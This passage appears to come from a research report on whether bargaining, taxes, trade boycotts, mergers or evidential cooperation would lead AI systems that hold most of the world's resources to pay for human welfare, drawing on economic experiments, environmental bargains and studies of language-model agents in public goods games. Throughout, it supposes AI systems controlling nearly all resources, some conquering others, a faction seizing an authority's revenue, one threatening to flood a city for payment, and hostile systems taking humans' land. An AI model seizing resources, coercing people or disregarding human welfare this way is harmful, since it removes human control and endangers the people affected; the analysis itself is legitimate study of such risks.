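### Groups of up to twenty

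Critics of the theorem have worried more about large groups. In Hoffman and Spitzer (1986), *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups*, groups of three, four, ten and twenty played the same basic game. According to McAdams, 93% of the 445 decisions produced the highest total payoff, and among groups of ten and twenty, 98% did. Showing students only their own payoffs reduced this rate from 94% to 91%.

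Hoffman and Spitzer list eight assumptions behind Coase's argument. The last is that agents will make mutually advantageous bargains when there are no transaction costs. This nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion, and logic alone does not guarantee it. The high success rates matter because they show that people often do make such bargains.

The result also bears on free riding. When one person controls a group's choice, the others may have to pay that person together, and each would prefer that the rest pay. Groups of twenty students overcame this problem almost every time. The 999 systems in the valley example face the same problem if the miner has the right to dig.

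But these students were placed in the bargain from the start, so none of them could skip the session and still collect a share of the gains. They also sat face to face, which makes a large difference. McAdams quotes the economist Alvin Roth's conclusion that disagreements and costly delays are "pervasive" in bargaining experiments, even when the gains from agreement are obvious. Most of that evidence comes from anonymous bargaining, and studies that compare the two find that people bargain more efficiently in person.

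Deryugina and colleagues summarise a statistical analysis of earlier experiments, which found that transaction costs and time limits make an efficient outcome less likely, while information and face-to-face contact make it more likely. Another review in their survey found that people are less willing to trade when one side knows more than the other. Time limits and missing information could be smaller problems for AI systems. It is less clear what would replace the social pressure of meeting in person, though inspecting each other's code might.

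Bar-Gill and Engel relaxed the assumption about property rights in an experiment. Either of two parties could block a deal and have the experimenter take away the good they were bargaining over, with minimal compensation. This had only a limited effect on efficiency. But the experimenter still enforced any contract the parties signed, so the result is no evidence that bargaining would protect humans from systems that could take their land and ignore the contract.

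### When people can stay out

In *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016), subjects played Dixit and Olson's two-stage game, in which participation is voluntary. They fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts.

Hong and Lim also let subjects communicate before deciding whether to attend, but found little evidence that this helped them coordinate on the efficient outcome. A promise to attend isn't binding, and a player who makes one still gains by staying away if enough others come. Messages between AI systems before a meeting may likewise add little unless the systems can commit to what they announce.

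Another experiment contradicts a central prediction about abstention. In the thousand-system example, the stable group shrinks as the systems care more about human welfare. Burger and Kolstad (2009), in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, found that coalitions grew when the public good became more valuable. They also found that people contributed more when they could form a coalition and less when the good's returns were uncertain. If AI systems behaved like these subjects, more of them would join the bargain as their concern for humans grew.

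A coalition's rules for its members also affect who joins. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested five sets of rules on 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each group stayed together for two practice rounds and ten that counted.

In their game, a contribution of *q* costs the contributor *q*² and is worth 10*q* to every member of the group, so the last unit costs about 2*q*. A player who thinks only of personal gain stops at 5, where the last unit costs 10, as much as it returns to that player. If all ten players act together, each unit is worth 100 to the group, and each player should give 50. A coalition of *k* players gains the most when each member gives 5*k*.

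The theory predicts a coalition of three. Suppose four players have joined, so that each gives 20 while the six outsiders give 5. All ten players together give 110, and each member gets 1,100 − 400 = 700. If one member leaves, the remaining three reduce their gifts to 15 and the total falls to 80, but the player who left gets 800 − 25 = 775. A fourth member would therefore rather leave. In a coalition of three, a member gets 575 whether they stay or leave.

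A possible remedy is to ask less of members. If they give only half of what would be best for the coalition, the theory predicts a coalition of six. Dannenberg and colleagues also tried a rule in which each member proposes a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal binds them all. The table compares the average contributions the theory predicts with those the students made.

| Rule | Predicted contribution | Actual contribution | Average coalition |
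|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 5 | 12.3 | None |
| Members give what is best for the coalition | 8 | 12.1 | 3.5 |
| Members give half of that | 11 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Members follow their lowest proposal | 8 | 14.8 | 5.1 |
| All ten must follow the lowest proposal | 50 | 22.1 | All ten |

The standard coalition was about as small as predicted, and on average the students contributed no more with it than when they decided alone. In the last five rounds, they contributed somewhat more with the coalition than without it, because contributions without it had declined. Asking less of members attracted no additional members, so the group lost part of what the members would otherwise have given.

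The lowest-proposal rule did better because members could respond to how many others had joined. Proposing a high minimum is also fairly safe, since it binds a member only if every other member proposes at least as much. Members set their contributions at 83% of the level that was best for the coalition, and at a lower percentage in larger coalitions. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that members may have disliked giving much more than outsiders, or that coordination was harder in larger coalitions.

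When the rule covered all ten players, contributions rose over time and some groups reached the ideal level of 50. Other groups stayed low because one or two players kept proposing small amounts. Each rule was tested with only ten groups, and comparisons of whole groups gave only weak statistical evidence that either lowest-proposal rule worked better than deciding alone.

Such a rule would work like a flexible assurance contract for the thousand systems. Each system would propose what fraction of its unit everyone should give, and the lowest proposal would apply to all. A system at the usual 1% could safely propose the whole unit, but a single system with no concern for humans would propose zero, and then no system would give anything. The students, by contrast, all valued the public good equally and knew that they did.

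### From four people to twelve

A group of only twelve was large enough to prevent most agreements in an experiment by Detemple and Kosfeld (*The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, 2025). They put 308 students into groups of four, eight or twelve for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points to keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot produced 2.4 points, which the whole group shared equally.

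The players could first try to commit themselves:

1. Each player decided, without seeing the others' choices, whether to be part of a binding agreement to put in all 10 points.
2. Those who were willing learned how many they were and voted. The agreement took effect only if all of them voted for it, and it cost each member 1 point.
3. Everyone else decided freely how much to put in.

If everyone commits, each player ends the round with 23 points instead of 10. If half commit, each member still gets 11. These payoffs are the same in all three group sizes because a player's return from each point falls as the group grows, keeping *nw*, in the report's earlier notation, at 2.4. Any effect of group size must therefore come from how people reach agreement, not from a change in what agreement is worth to them.

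| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a binding agreement | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Attempts in which everyone was willing | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Success when everyone was willing | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Success when most, but not all, were willing | 44% | 11% | 13% |

"Most" here means at least three-quarters of the group. When everyone was willing, group size made no clear difference, but in larger groups someone nearly always stayed out. The remaining players then had to decide whether to go ahead without that player, and the larger groups usually failed at this point.

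About a fifth of the students who took part in such votes always rejected an agreement that left someone out, even though it would have earned them more than no agreement. These students almost always voted yes when everyone had joined, so they objected to someone staying out rather than to the commitment itself. Detemple and Kosfeld found about the same share of objectors at every group size, but a larger group is more likely to include at least one. If each willing player has a 20% chance of being an objector, the chance of having no objectors is 51% with three willing players, 21% with seven, and 9% with eleven.

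By the same arithmetic, an agreement among a thousand systems would fail about half the time if 999 of them were otherwise willing but each had a 1-in-1,400 chance of objecting.

In Okada's model, the prospect of such a refusal makes everyone attend, but the students' refusals did not have this effect. Those who stayed out usually did so again after an agreement failed, and even more often in larger groups. The experiment did not directly test Okada's model, because players could not renegotiate within a round. Still, it shows that a refusal may prevent a deal without persuading anyone to join the next one.

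AI systems without a dislike of unfairness might do better than the students in groups of twelve. If all the players cared only about their own points and could settle who should join, half of them would form an agreement in every round. The average contribution would then be 5 points, which is less than in the groups of four but more than twice the average in the groups of twelve. But these systems would have no reason to give anything when no agreement formed, whereas the students still gave an average of 3.7 points in groups of four and 1.6 in groups of twelve.

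Hoffman and Spitzer's groups of twenty almost always succeeded, while Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of twelve almost always failed. The two games differ in too many ways to identify a single cause. Hoffman and Spitzer's students talked in person, could pay one another and were all part of the bargain. Detemple and Kosfeld's players made separate decisions, had no stage for side payments and could stay out. The thousand systems could talk and pay one another but could also stay out, so neither experiment closely matches their situation.

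Evidence from villages also suggests that smaller groups do not always organise better. Detemple and Kosfeld cite research on communal resources in which groups of 60 to 80 households organised themselves most successfully. They caution that group size may be a result of success as well as a cause, since a community that manages its forest well may attract or keep more members.

### Bargains over houses, birds and a river

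Bargains outside the laboratory involve larger stakes and real courts, but they are harder to interpret. Deryugina and colleagues collected cases in which people, companies or governments negotiated over environmental harm. In such cases, nobody can observe which outcome would have been efficient, or what the parties would have done if the other side had held the rights. A voluntary agreement shows only that each side expected to be better off.

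In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, for well above market value after residents raised health concerns about fly ash from the company's coal-fired power plant. All 221 residents left. The town's lawyers had threatened to sue, but no one filed a lawsuit.

Cheshire shows that one party can make a deal with many others when each of them owns something. A household that refused to sell would not have received the payment, so it had little to gain from free riding. The residents also had a legal claim that a court might enforce. Deryugina and colleagues note that almost every polluter that paid in their cases seems to have done so to avoid a court order. The deal probably left those who signed it better off, but it does not show that moving the town was better than cleaning up the plant.

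A case from California is closer to the problem of humans who own nothing. Migrating birds need wetlands in February and March, but farmers long ago turned much of the Central Valley's habitat into fields. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, paid 33 rice farmers to flood 10,000 acres during those months. It used a reverse auction, in which farmers state the payment they want and the buyer chooses among the offers. The flooding cost less than $100 an acre, a fraction of what permanent wetlands would have cost.

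The birds could not pay or refuse anything, but they benefited because people who cared about them paid through an organisation that could negotiate on their behalf. The auction also reduced the problem of hidden values, since a farmer who demanded too much could lose the contract to a neighbour. Both the farmers and the organisation presumably preferred the deal to no deal. But anyone who liked the birds could enjoy their return without donating. If many people did so, the efficient amount of flooding was more than 10,000 acres, though we cannot tell from this case by how much.

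Deryugina and colleagues found that most of the substantial bargains involved a government or an environmental group acting for a large population. Such an agent replaces thousands of negotiations with one, but it still needs money. Governments can raise it through taxes, as the city council of Santa Maria, California, did when it taxed residents near a foul-smelling feedlot and used the revenue to pay the owner to close it. Environmental groups depend on donations but can still achieve a lot. One Dutch organisation has been buying land for nature reserves since 1905 and now maintains almost 2.5% of the country.

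Direct payments by a group of beneficiaries are rarer. In 2016, the owners of apartments in a New York loft building together paid $11 million for the air rights next door to keep developers from blocking their view. Owners on higher floors paid more. An owner's floor may have indicated how much the view was worth to them, which would make it harder for an owner near the top to claim not to care about it. AI systems have no equally visible sign of how much they value human welfare.

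A dispute over salt in the Rhine is a useful comparison for parties with no government above them. A French state-owned potassium mine had been dumping chlorides into the river since 1931, which damaged farming and drinking water downstream in the Netherlands. In 1972, four countries agreed to compensate the mine for profits it would lose by polluting less. France paid 30% of the cost and the Netherlands 34%, while Germany and Switzerland, whose companies also polluted the river, paid the rest. The bargaining was so difficult that the Netherlands at one point recalled its ambassador to France.

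The countries renegotiated in 1991. Switzerland's share fell from 6% to 3% because its main source of chlorides had closed, and a quarter of the money went to purifying water in the Netherlands, now that this had become economical. This supports the idea that parties can renegotiate a deal when they find a better one. But there were only four countries, they had many other dealings with one another, and their first agreement came about four decades after the dumping began.

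Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to reduce sulphur emissions from smelters in north-western Russia. The effort failed, partly because of the disorder after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly because contracts in Russia were difficult to write and enforce.

Such collections probably make bargaining look better than it is, because they miss deals that nobody proposed and many that needed no government and weren't newsworthy enough to leave a record. Deryugina and colleagues also found many disputes in which bargaining looked feasible but the parties went to court, often because they disagreed about who held the right. They conclude that Coasean bargaining usually complements regulation instead of replacing it, with international disputes as the main exception.

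### Language models in games and markets

Researchers have also begun to test AI agents in similar situations. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language model agents played a repeated public goods game and could choose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Some conventional models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models (2024), which reason at length before answering, had much more trouble cooperating.

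One possible explanation is that a model that reasons longer is more likely to notice that it earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. Each of the thousand systems faces the same calculation, with 0.99 to gain. If this explanation is right, greater intelligence alone would not solve the free-rider problem and might make it worse. But a more capable model might see the value of a binding agreement and know how to propose one. Results from 2024 models cannot show which tendency would prevail in systems capable enough to hold most of the world's resources.

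*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, tested a different part of the optimistic argument. Customers' AI agents searched for businesses, whose own agents replied with offers. The models included GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025). The best models came close to the most efficient outcome when search worked ideally, but results worsened as the market grew. Customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so a fast reply was 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one.

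These were purchases of private goods, so free riding did not arise. The experiment bears on the second premise because it shows that easy communication does not guarantee good deals if the agents use it badly. Later models may well have overcome this weakness, which is a failure of skill, whereas refusing to contribute in a public goods game can be a skilful choice.

Neither experiment asked the agents to pay for human welfare, and no published study seems to have tested bargaining among AI systems over it. In such experiments, a model plays an assigned role for tokens it cannot spend outside the game. A model that gives generously may be imitating the cooperative people in its training data, and one that keeps everything may be treating the task as a puzzle about maximising a score. Either way, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real resource such as a power station.

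The number of agents can also be misleading. A researcher can start a thousand copies of one model, but these are not a thousand independent parties with their own aims. If the copies all contribute, they may just have responded to the same instructions in the same way. A more realistic test would use models from different developers, give them different and partly hidden preferences, let them refuse to take part, and have them bargain over a public good that benefits people outside the negotiation.

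## Compulsion, sanctions, mergers and correlated choices

Detemple and Kosfeld's groups of twelve students usually failed to reach an agreement because somebody stayed out. AI systems might avoid that failure without relying on each one to join a bargain freely. An authority could forbid staying out, or a trade boycott could penalize it. Mergers could reduce the number of parties that have to agree. Systems that think alike might also contribute because each takes its own choice as a sign of what the others will do.

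### A tax that the systems vote for

Dixit and Olson end their argument against the Coase theorem by outlining a kind of coercion that restores efficiency. In their two-stage game, the inefficiency starts when parties choose whether to attend. A duty to attend would be a mild form of compulsion that addresses this directly, but it would achieve little unless systems also had to accept the result. Otherwise, a system could attend, reject every proposal and keep its unit.

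Forethought favours a government that taxes everyone and funds the shared goods its citizens vote for. It has future people in mind, but the reasoning carries over to the thousand-system example. If a tax takes a share *t* of every unit, each system keeps 1 − *t* for itself and gets 10*t* from the welfare that humans enjoy, so its utility is

*u* = 1 + 9*t*

Every system does best with a 100% tax, and humans receive 1,000 units. Voting for the tax is safer than giving, because the tax takes the voter's unit only if it takes everyone else's too.

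Forethought concedes that taxation makes some citizens pay for goods they don't value and may leave goods that only a minority wants without money. It would prefer a method that let any group fund what its members value without charging anyone else, but it doubts that one exists. The table shows what happens if the thousand systems vote by simple majority on a 100% tax to be spent on humans.

| Systems that care about humans | Sum of all weights | Result of the vote | Units for humans from the tax |
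|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 1% | 10 | Passes | 1,000 |
| 600 at 1% | 6 | Passes | 1,000 |
| 600 at 0.15% | 0.9 | Passes | 1,000 |
| 400 at 10% | 40 | Fails | 0 |

With 600 supporters at 1%, the other 400 systems each lose a unit and get nothing for it. With 600 supporters at 0.15%, humans get more than an efficient bargain would give them, because the combined weights are below 1. Each supporter gains 0.5 from the tax, but the 400 opponents could offer 0.9 units each to have it repealed. That would give each supporter 0.6 and leave both sides better off, but humans would receive nothing. Humans therefore benefit here if the systems find it hard to bargain after the vote. With 400 supporters at 10%, the vote fails even though the systems' concern is far greater than the cost, and the supporters would have to use a private contract instead.

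A common treasury also attracts threats. Forethought points out that a group able to fund what all its members like is also easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Forethought doesn't expect this to leave the group worse off overall by the group's own standards. But if a system threatens to flood a city unless the treasury pays, the city's residents bear the risk that the negotiation goes wrong.

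### Who would found the authority

Founding an authority that can collect the tax is a public good, as is enforcing a promise to help humans. Suppose it takes 50 units to build the inspection and enforcement that a full tax requires, and 50 systems each contribute their whole unit. The authority then collects 950 units from the other systems and spends them on humans, which leaves every system, including the founders, with a utility of 9.5. A system that refused to help would not have kept its unit, because the tax would have taken it anyway.

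So a system can be less tempted to let others found the authority than to let others feed humans. A lower tax brings back the temptation to avoid founding it. If the authority takes only half a unit from each taxpayer, a system that avoids being a founder keeps the other half.

A harder problem is that 50 systems that can force 950 others to pay can also keep the revenue, and, as Acemoglu argues about rulers, nobody could hold them to a promise not to. If the 50 divide the 950 units among themselves, each gets 19, twice the 9.5 it would get from spending them all on humans. If *k* rulers split the revenue, each gets 950/*k*, which is more than 9.5 whenever *k* is below 100. An authority run by 300 systems would therefore rather spend the revenue on humans, but a faction of 60 that took control of it would rather keep the revenue.

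An organisation can coerce its members without standing above them. *Abiding by the Vote*, by Schneider and Slantchev, studies states that split into supporters and opponents of a joint action. Each side can spend resources to get its way, and votes are not binding. The paper identifies two kinds of organisation whose members create the coercion themselves. Neither kind is clearly better, and both last only if the members care enough about the future. AI systems could meet that condition more easily than governments facing an election if they expect to exist for millions of years, but not if they expect a rival to destroy them next month.

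Forethought recommends maintaining one or a few governments with the power to tax after superintelligent AI arrives. Keeping an existing authority is easier than founding one among a thousand armed equals. While human governments can still tax the owners of AI systems, they could write a duty to provide for humans into the institutions that the systems later inherit. Once the systems hold most resources, that duty would last only as long as enough of them wanted to enforce it.

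### Refusing to trade with those that don't pay

Systems without a common authority could still penalize those that abstain. Forethought is fairly pessimistic about social pressure, the mildest form of penalty. Praise and blame probably work best within communities of at most hundreds or thousands, and norms are hard to renegotiate when they demand the wrong contribution or punish people too harshly.

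A trade boycott has more force. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, observe that trade is easier to sustain than a public good. Trade takes place between pairs, so a country can answer a partner's tariff with a tariff on that partner alone, but it can't withhold a stable climate from one polluting country. Countries could use trade to support the public good through an agreement whose members supply the good, trade freely with one another and restrict trade with everyone else.

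The economist William Nordhaus proposed such a "climate club" in 2015. His analysis assumed that outsiders would promise not to retaliate against the club's tariffs, but Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise isn't credible. If outsiders can retaliate, the club helps only if a country gains more from free trade with everyone than it saves by free riding.

In the thousand-system example, free riding saves 0.99. Let *v* be what a system gains from trading with any one other system. If *v* × 999 is less than 0.99, a boycott cannot make contributing worthwhile. If it is more, a system does better by joining the boycott and giving its unit once the number of others that have joined exceeds

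999/2 + 0.99/(2*v*)

| Gain from each trading partner | Gain from all 999 | Others that must join before joining pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 995 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 | 550 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 505 |

The number is always more than half, because those outside the boycott still trade with one another. The boycott is stable both when every system has joined and when none has, because no system gains by being the first to leave or the first to join.

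The formula also shows which AI systems a boycott could hurt. Systems that specialise, for example one in chips and another in power stations, lose a lot when partners refuse to deal with them, while a system that can make everything it needs loses almost nothing. Systems may depend less on trade as they become more capable.

### What happened when students linked the two

Barrett and Dannenberg tested linked cooperation on 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five. Each student repeatedly chose between a red card, which contributed to the public good, and a black card, which did not. The instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods. The payoffs below, in tokens, come from the version with large gains from trade.

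| What a student does | What the other four do | Unlinked game | Linked game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | Contribute | 22 | 22 |
| Keeps | Contribute | 25 | 13 |
| Contributes | Keep | 14 | 2 |
| Keeps | Keep | 17 | 17 |

Linking removes the reward for being the only free rider, but it makes being the only contributor much worse. When the gains from trade were small, a student in the linked game who kept their tokens while the others contributed got 13 tokens instead of 14, so free riding carried little penalty.

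After five rounds of the unlinked game, the groups voted four times on which game to play for the next five rounds. Under the unilateral rule, one vote imposed the linked game, and everyone could still play either card. Under the multilateral rule, linking needed three votes when the gains from trade were large and four when they were small, and those who had voted for it had to contribute. Each condition had 20 groups.

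| Rule and gains from trade | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, large | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, large | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, small | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, small | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that did not link contributed between 17% and 36% in the last five rounds. So linking could work very well, but it was risky under the unilateral rule, where about half the groups failed to coordinate when gains from trade were small. In 15 of 18 such failures, the groups either kept failing or gave up on linking. Under the multilateral rule, groups were slower to try linking but almost always succeeded when they did. In a further test, majority voting without the commitment to contribute did no better than the unilateral rule.

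The experiment's conditions favoured linking more than real ones would. The rules enforced the boycott automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to go through with it, and trade continued undisturbed in groups that did not link. But the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, does resemble the multilateral rule. It bans trade in certain ozone-destroying chemicals between members and non-members, and it took effect only after a minimum number of countries had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg cite research showing that early members' adoption led others to follow. No climate treaty up to 2019 made such a link to trade.

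### Who bears the cost of a boycott

Refusing to trade hurts both sides. Suppose each of 1,000 systems gains 0.01 from each trading partner. If one system abstains from contributing to humans and the other 999 boycott it, it loses 9.99 and each of the others loses 0.01. If 300 abstain, each system in the boycott loses 3, three times its contribution to humans.

Even a loss of 0.01 tempts a member to trade secretly with the absentee, because the trade recovers the loss and barely weakens the boycott. If every member does this, the absentee loses nothing. Ellingsen and Paltseva describe the same weakness in their 2011 study of goods whose owners can exclude others. If the members of a club had to keep outsiders out forever, everyone would join and the club would provide the efficient amount of the good. But the members, like the family that bought the cable, profit by selling access later,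 and the better the terms outsiders expect, the smaller the club. To deter secret trades, the systems could also boycott any member that makes them, but someone would have to pay for the monitoring needed to detect them.

Humans could suffer from a boycott meant to help them. If a system that stays out of the bargain runs a city's water supply, for example, a boycott could cut off its spare parts. A boycott can also support a goal that humans would hate. If 550 systems refused to trade with any system that left farmland to humans, the other systems could be better off taking the land.

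### Ten blocs instead of a thousand systems

A merger changes what a system counts as its own benefit. Suppose 100 of the thousand systems form a bloc that acts as one and gives each member's utility equal weight. A unit spent on one member's private project is still worth 1 to the bloc, since the other members don't care about it. A unit spent on humans is also worth 1 to the bloc, since it is worth 0.01 to each of the 100 members. The bloc therefore loses nothing by giving to humans, even if nobody else gives.

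| Division of the thousand systems | Value to each bloc of one unit for humans | Fewest blocs that gain by giving | Units those blocs give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 single systems | 0.01 | 101 | 101 |
| 100 blocs of 10 | 0.1 | 11 | 110 |
| 20 blocs of 50 | 0.5 | 3 | 150 |
| 10 blocs of 100 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| 8 blocs of 125 | 1.25 | 1 | 125 |

Ten blocs need at most 45 pairwise negotiations instead of 499,500. More importantly, a bloc of 100 gains nothing by staying out. If the other nine give everything, it gets 1,000 whether it keeps its own 100 units or gives them. Any bloc of more than 100 systems does better by giving everything, whatever the others do. Eight blocs of 125 would therefore all give everything without a contract, and humans would receive 1,000 units.

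But the systems have no more reason to merge for the sake of humans than they had for signing a contract, since systems that stayed out would still gain more than those that joined. Mergers would help if the systems merged for other reasons, such as cheaper production or protection against attack.

Systems could get some of the effect of merging by letting a representative commit their units. The representative must be able to bind them, since members that can withdraw after the negotiation are separate parties again. Members have a reason to choose a representative that cares less about humans than they do. With 20 blocs of 50, each of the three blocs that contribute gains 25, while each of the other 17 gains 75. A representative with no concern for humans could credibly refuse to join, leaving three other blocs to contribute.

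### When a few systems rule the blocs

Merging helps only if the bloc adds up each member's concern for the shared good. In Forethought's spending model, a single owner of all the wealth spent nothing on that good, because its concern was slight and did not grow with its wealth.

Suppose ten systems each conquer 99 others, and only the conquerors' preferences count. This again leaves ten parties with 100 units each, but each now values a unit spent on humans at 0.01, not 1. Their weights add up to 0.1, so even a perfect bargain among them would spend nothing on humans. A peaceful merger could end the same way if one member gained control of the bloc's decisions, or if the members built a joint successor that pursued only the strongest member's aims.

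Copies of one model that want the same outcome also count as a single party. If a thousand copies all want the same laboratory built, and each values a unit spent on humans at 1% of a unit spent on the laboratory, they have no more reason to spend resources on humans than a single owner with the same values would. If instead each copy wants resources for its own use, they are a thousand parties, even though they run the same code. Counting models or companies is therefore not enough to find the effective number of parties.

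Mergers also make hostile systems more effective. In the earlier example, 100 systems each gave human welfare a weight of −8%. Separately, each would spend at most 0.08 units to prevent one unit's worth of human welfare, and would prefer that another system do so. If they merged into a bloc that added their weights together, it would spend up to 8 units. Humans might prefer ten caring blocs to a thousand caring systems, but if there are only ten blocs, one with the wrong aims controls a tenth of everything.

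### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Copies that want different things for themselves might still choose alike. If a thousand of them run the same code and face the same decision, a copy that gives has good reason to think the others are giving too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. A copy that reasons this way compares a world in which nearly all the copies give with one in which nearly all of them keep, and so it chooses to give.

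The similarity doesn't have to be perfect. Let *d* be how much more likely a system thinks each of the others is to give if it gives than if it keeps. It expects its own gift to go with 999*d* extra gifts, each worth 0.01 to it, so it gives if

9.99*d* > 0.99

It therefore needs *d* to exceed about 10 percentage points, or about a hundredth of a percentage point with a million systems. Free riding in this example normally gets no less tempting as the population grows, but weak evidence about very many others can outweigh the sacrifice.

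Forethought applies the idea on a far larger scale, under the name evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is vast, or if there are many universes, it may contain enormous numbers of agents who reason in similar ways but can never communicate. An agent who spends on a good they all value gets evidence that they do the same. An agent who spends on a private project gets evidence that they all spend on their own private projects, most of which are worthless to it. Roughly, the advantage of the shared good is

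(similar agents who share the agent's wider values) ÷ (similar agents who share its private aims)

with each agent weighted by how closely its decision matches. Forethought suggests that this ratio could exceed 10³⁰. It would then outweigh almost any preference for private projects, and nobody would have to enforce a contract. Even a single ruler of the Earth would have reason to pay for shared goods, whereas in an ordinary bargain a ruler has nobody to match its contributions.

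Forethought's contributors disagree about how large the ratio is, because agents who reason alike may also want similar things for themselves. For copies that all want the same laboratory, the ratio is 1, so the argument gives them no reason to help humans.

### The dispute over evidence and causes

The argument fails at its first step under causal decision theory, where an agent should consider only the effects of its own action. One system's gift doesn't cause the others to give, so whatever they do, the system is 0.99 better off keeping its unit.

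A standard example supports this view. Suppose a gene causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would then be evidence of cancer, but giving it up would not remove the gene. A causal theorist thinks it foolish to avoid smoking just because doing so would be evidence of not having the gene, and would say the same of a system that gives up a unit for that kind of reason. Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that a person who already notices the craving learns nothing more about the gene from lighting a cigarette. They add that in a game between two exact copies, evidential reasoners both cooperate and do better than two causal reasoners.

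Some philosophers and AI researchers take a third position, that two machines running the same program on the same input are making one decision in two places. On this view, exact copies should cooperate for a stronger reason than that each one's choice is evidence of the other's. The reason is weaker for systems from different developers, because their programs are only similar.

The evidential defence against the smoking example holds that a person who knows about the craving learns nothing more from smoking. By the same reasoning, an AI system that has read its own code and the others' may learn nothing more about the others from giving. Once it can see that 900 others have given, its own choice gives it no further evidence about them, and it is again choosing between keeping one unit and gaining a hundredth of a unit. The inspection that would help systems enforce contracts could therefore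 weaken the evidential reason to contribute. A commitment to cooperate made before any inspection might preserve that reason.

Enough of the systems also have to reason evidentially. If 200 of the thousand reason evidentially and closely match one another, while the other 800 reason causally, the 200 give their units and the 800 keep theirs. If only 80 reason evidentially, their matched gifts are worth 0.8 to each of them, less than the unit each gives up, so humans receive nothing. Forethought accepts that evidential cooperation works only if agents want to take part, which depends on their decision theory and on how closely they think others' choices match their own.

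Even if every system accepts the argument, humans face a further risk, because the goods that agents across the universe have in common may not include the welfare of people on Earth. Forethought sees the variety of minds involved as a possible advantage, since a bargain among humans might unduly favour human-like minds over others that could experience more joy or freedom with the same resources. Suppose a system gives a weight of 1% to humans and another 1% to happy minds of any kind. If the other 999 systems that care about humans match its choice, a unit spent on humans is worth 10 to it. If a billion agents elsewhere match its spending on happy minds, a unit spent on them is worth 10 million. Humans might count as happy minds too, but the system would do better by its own standards to create whichever kind needs the fewest resources.
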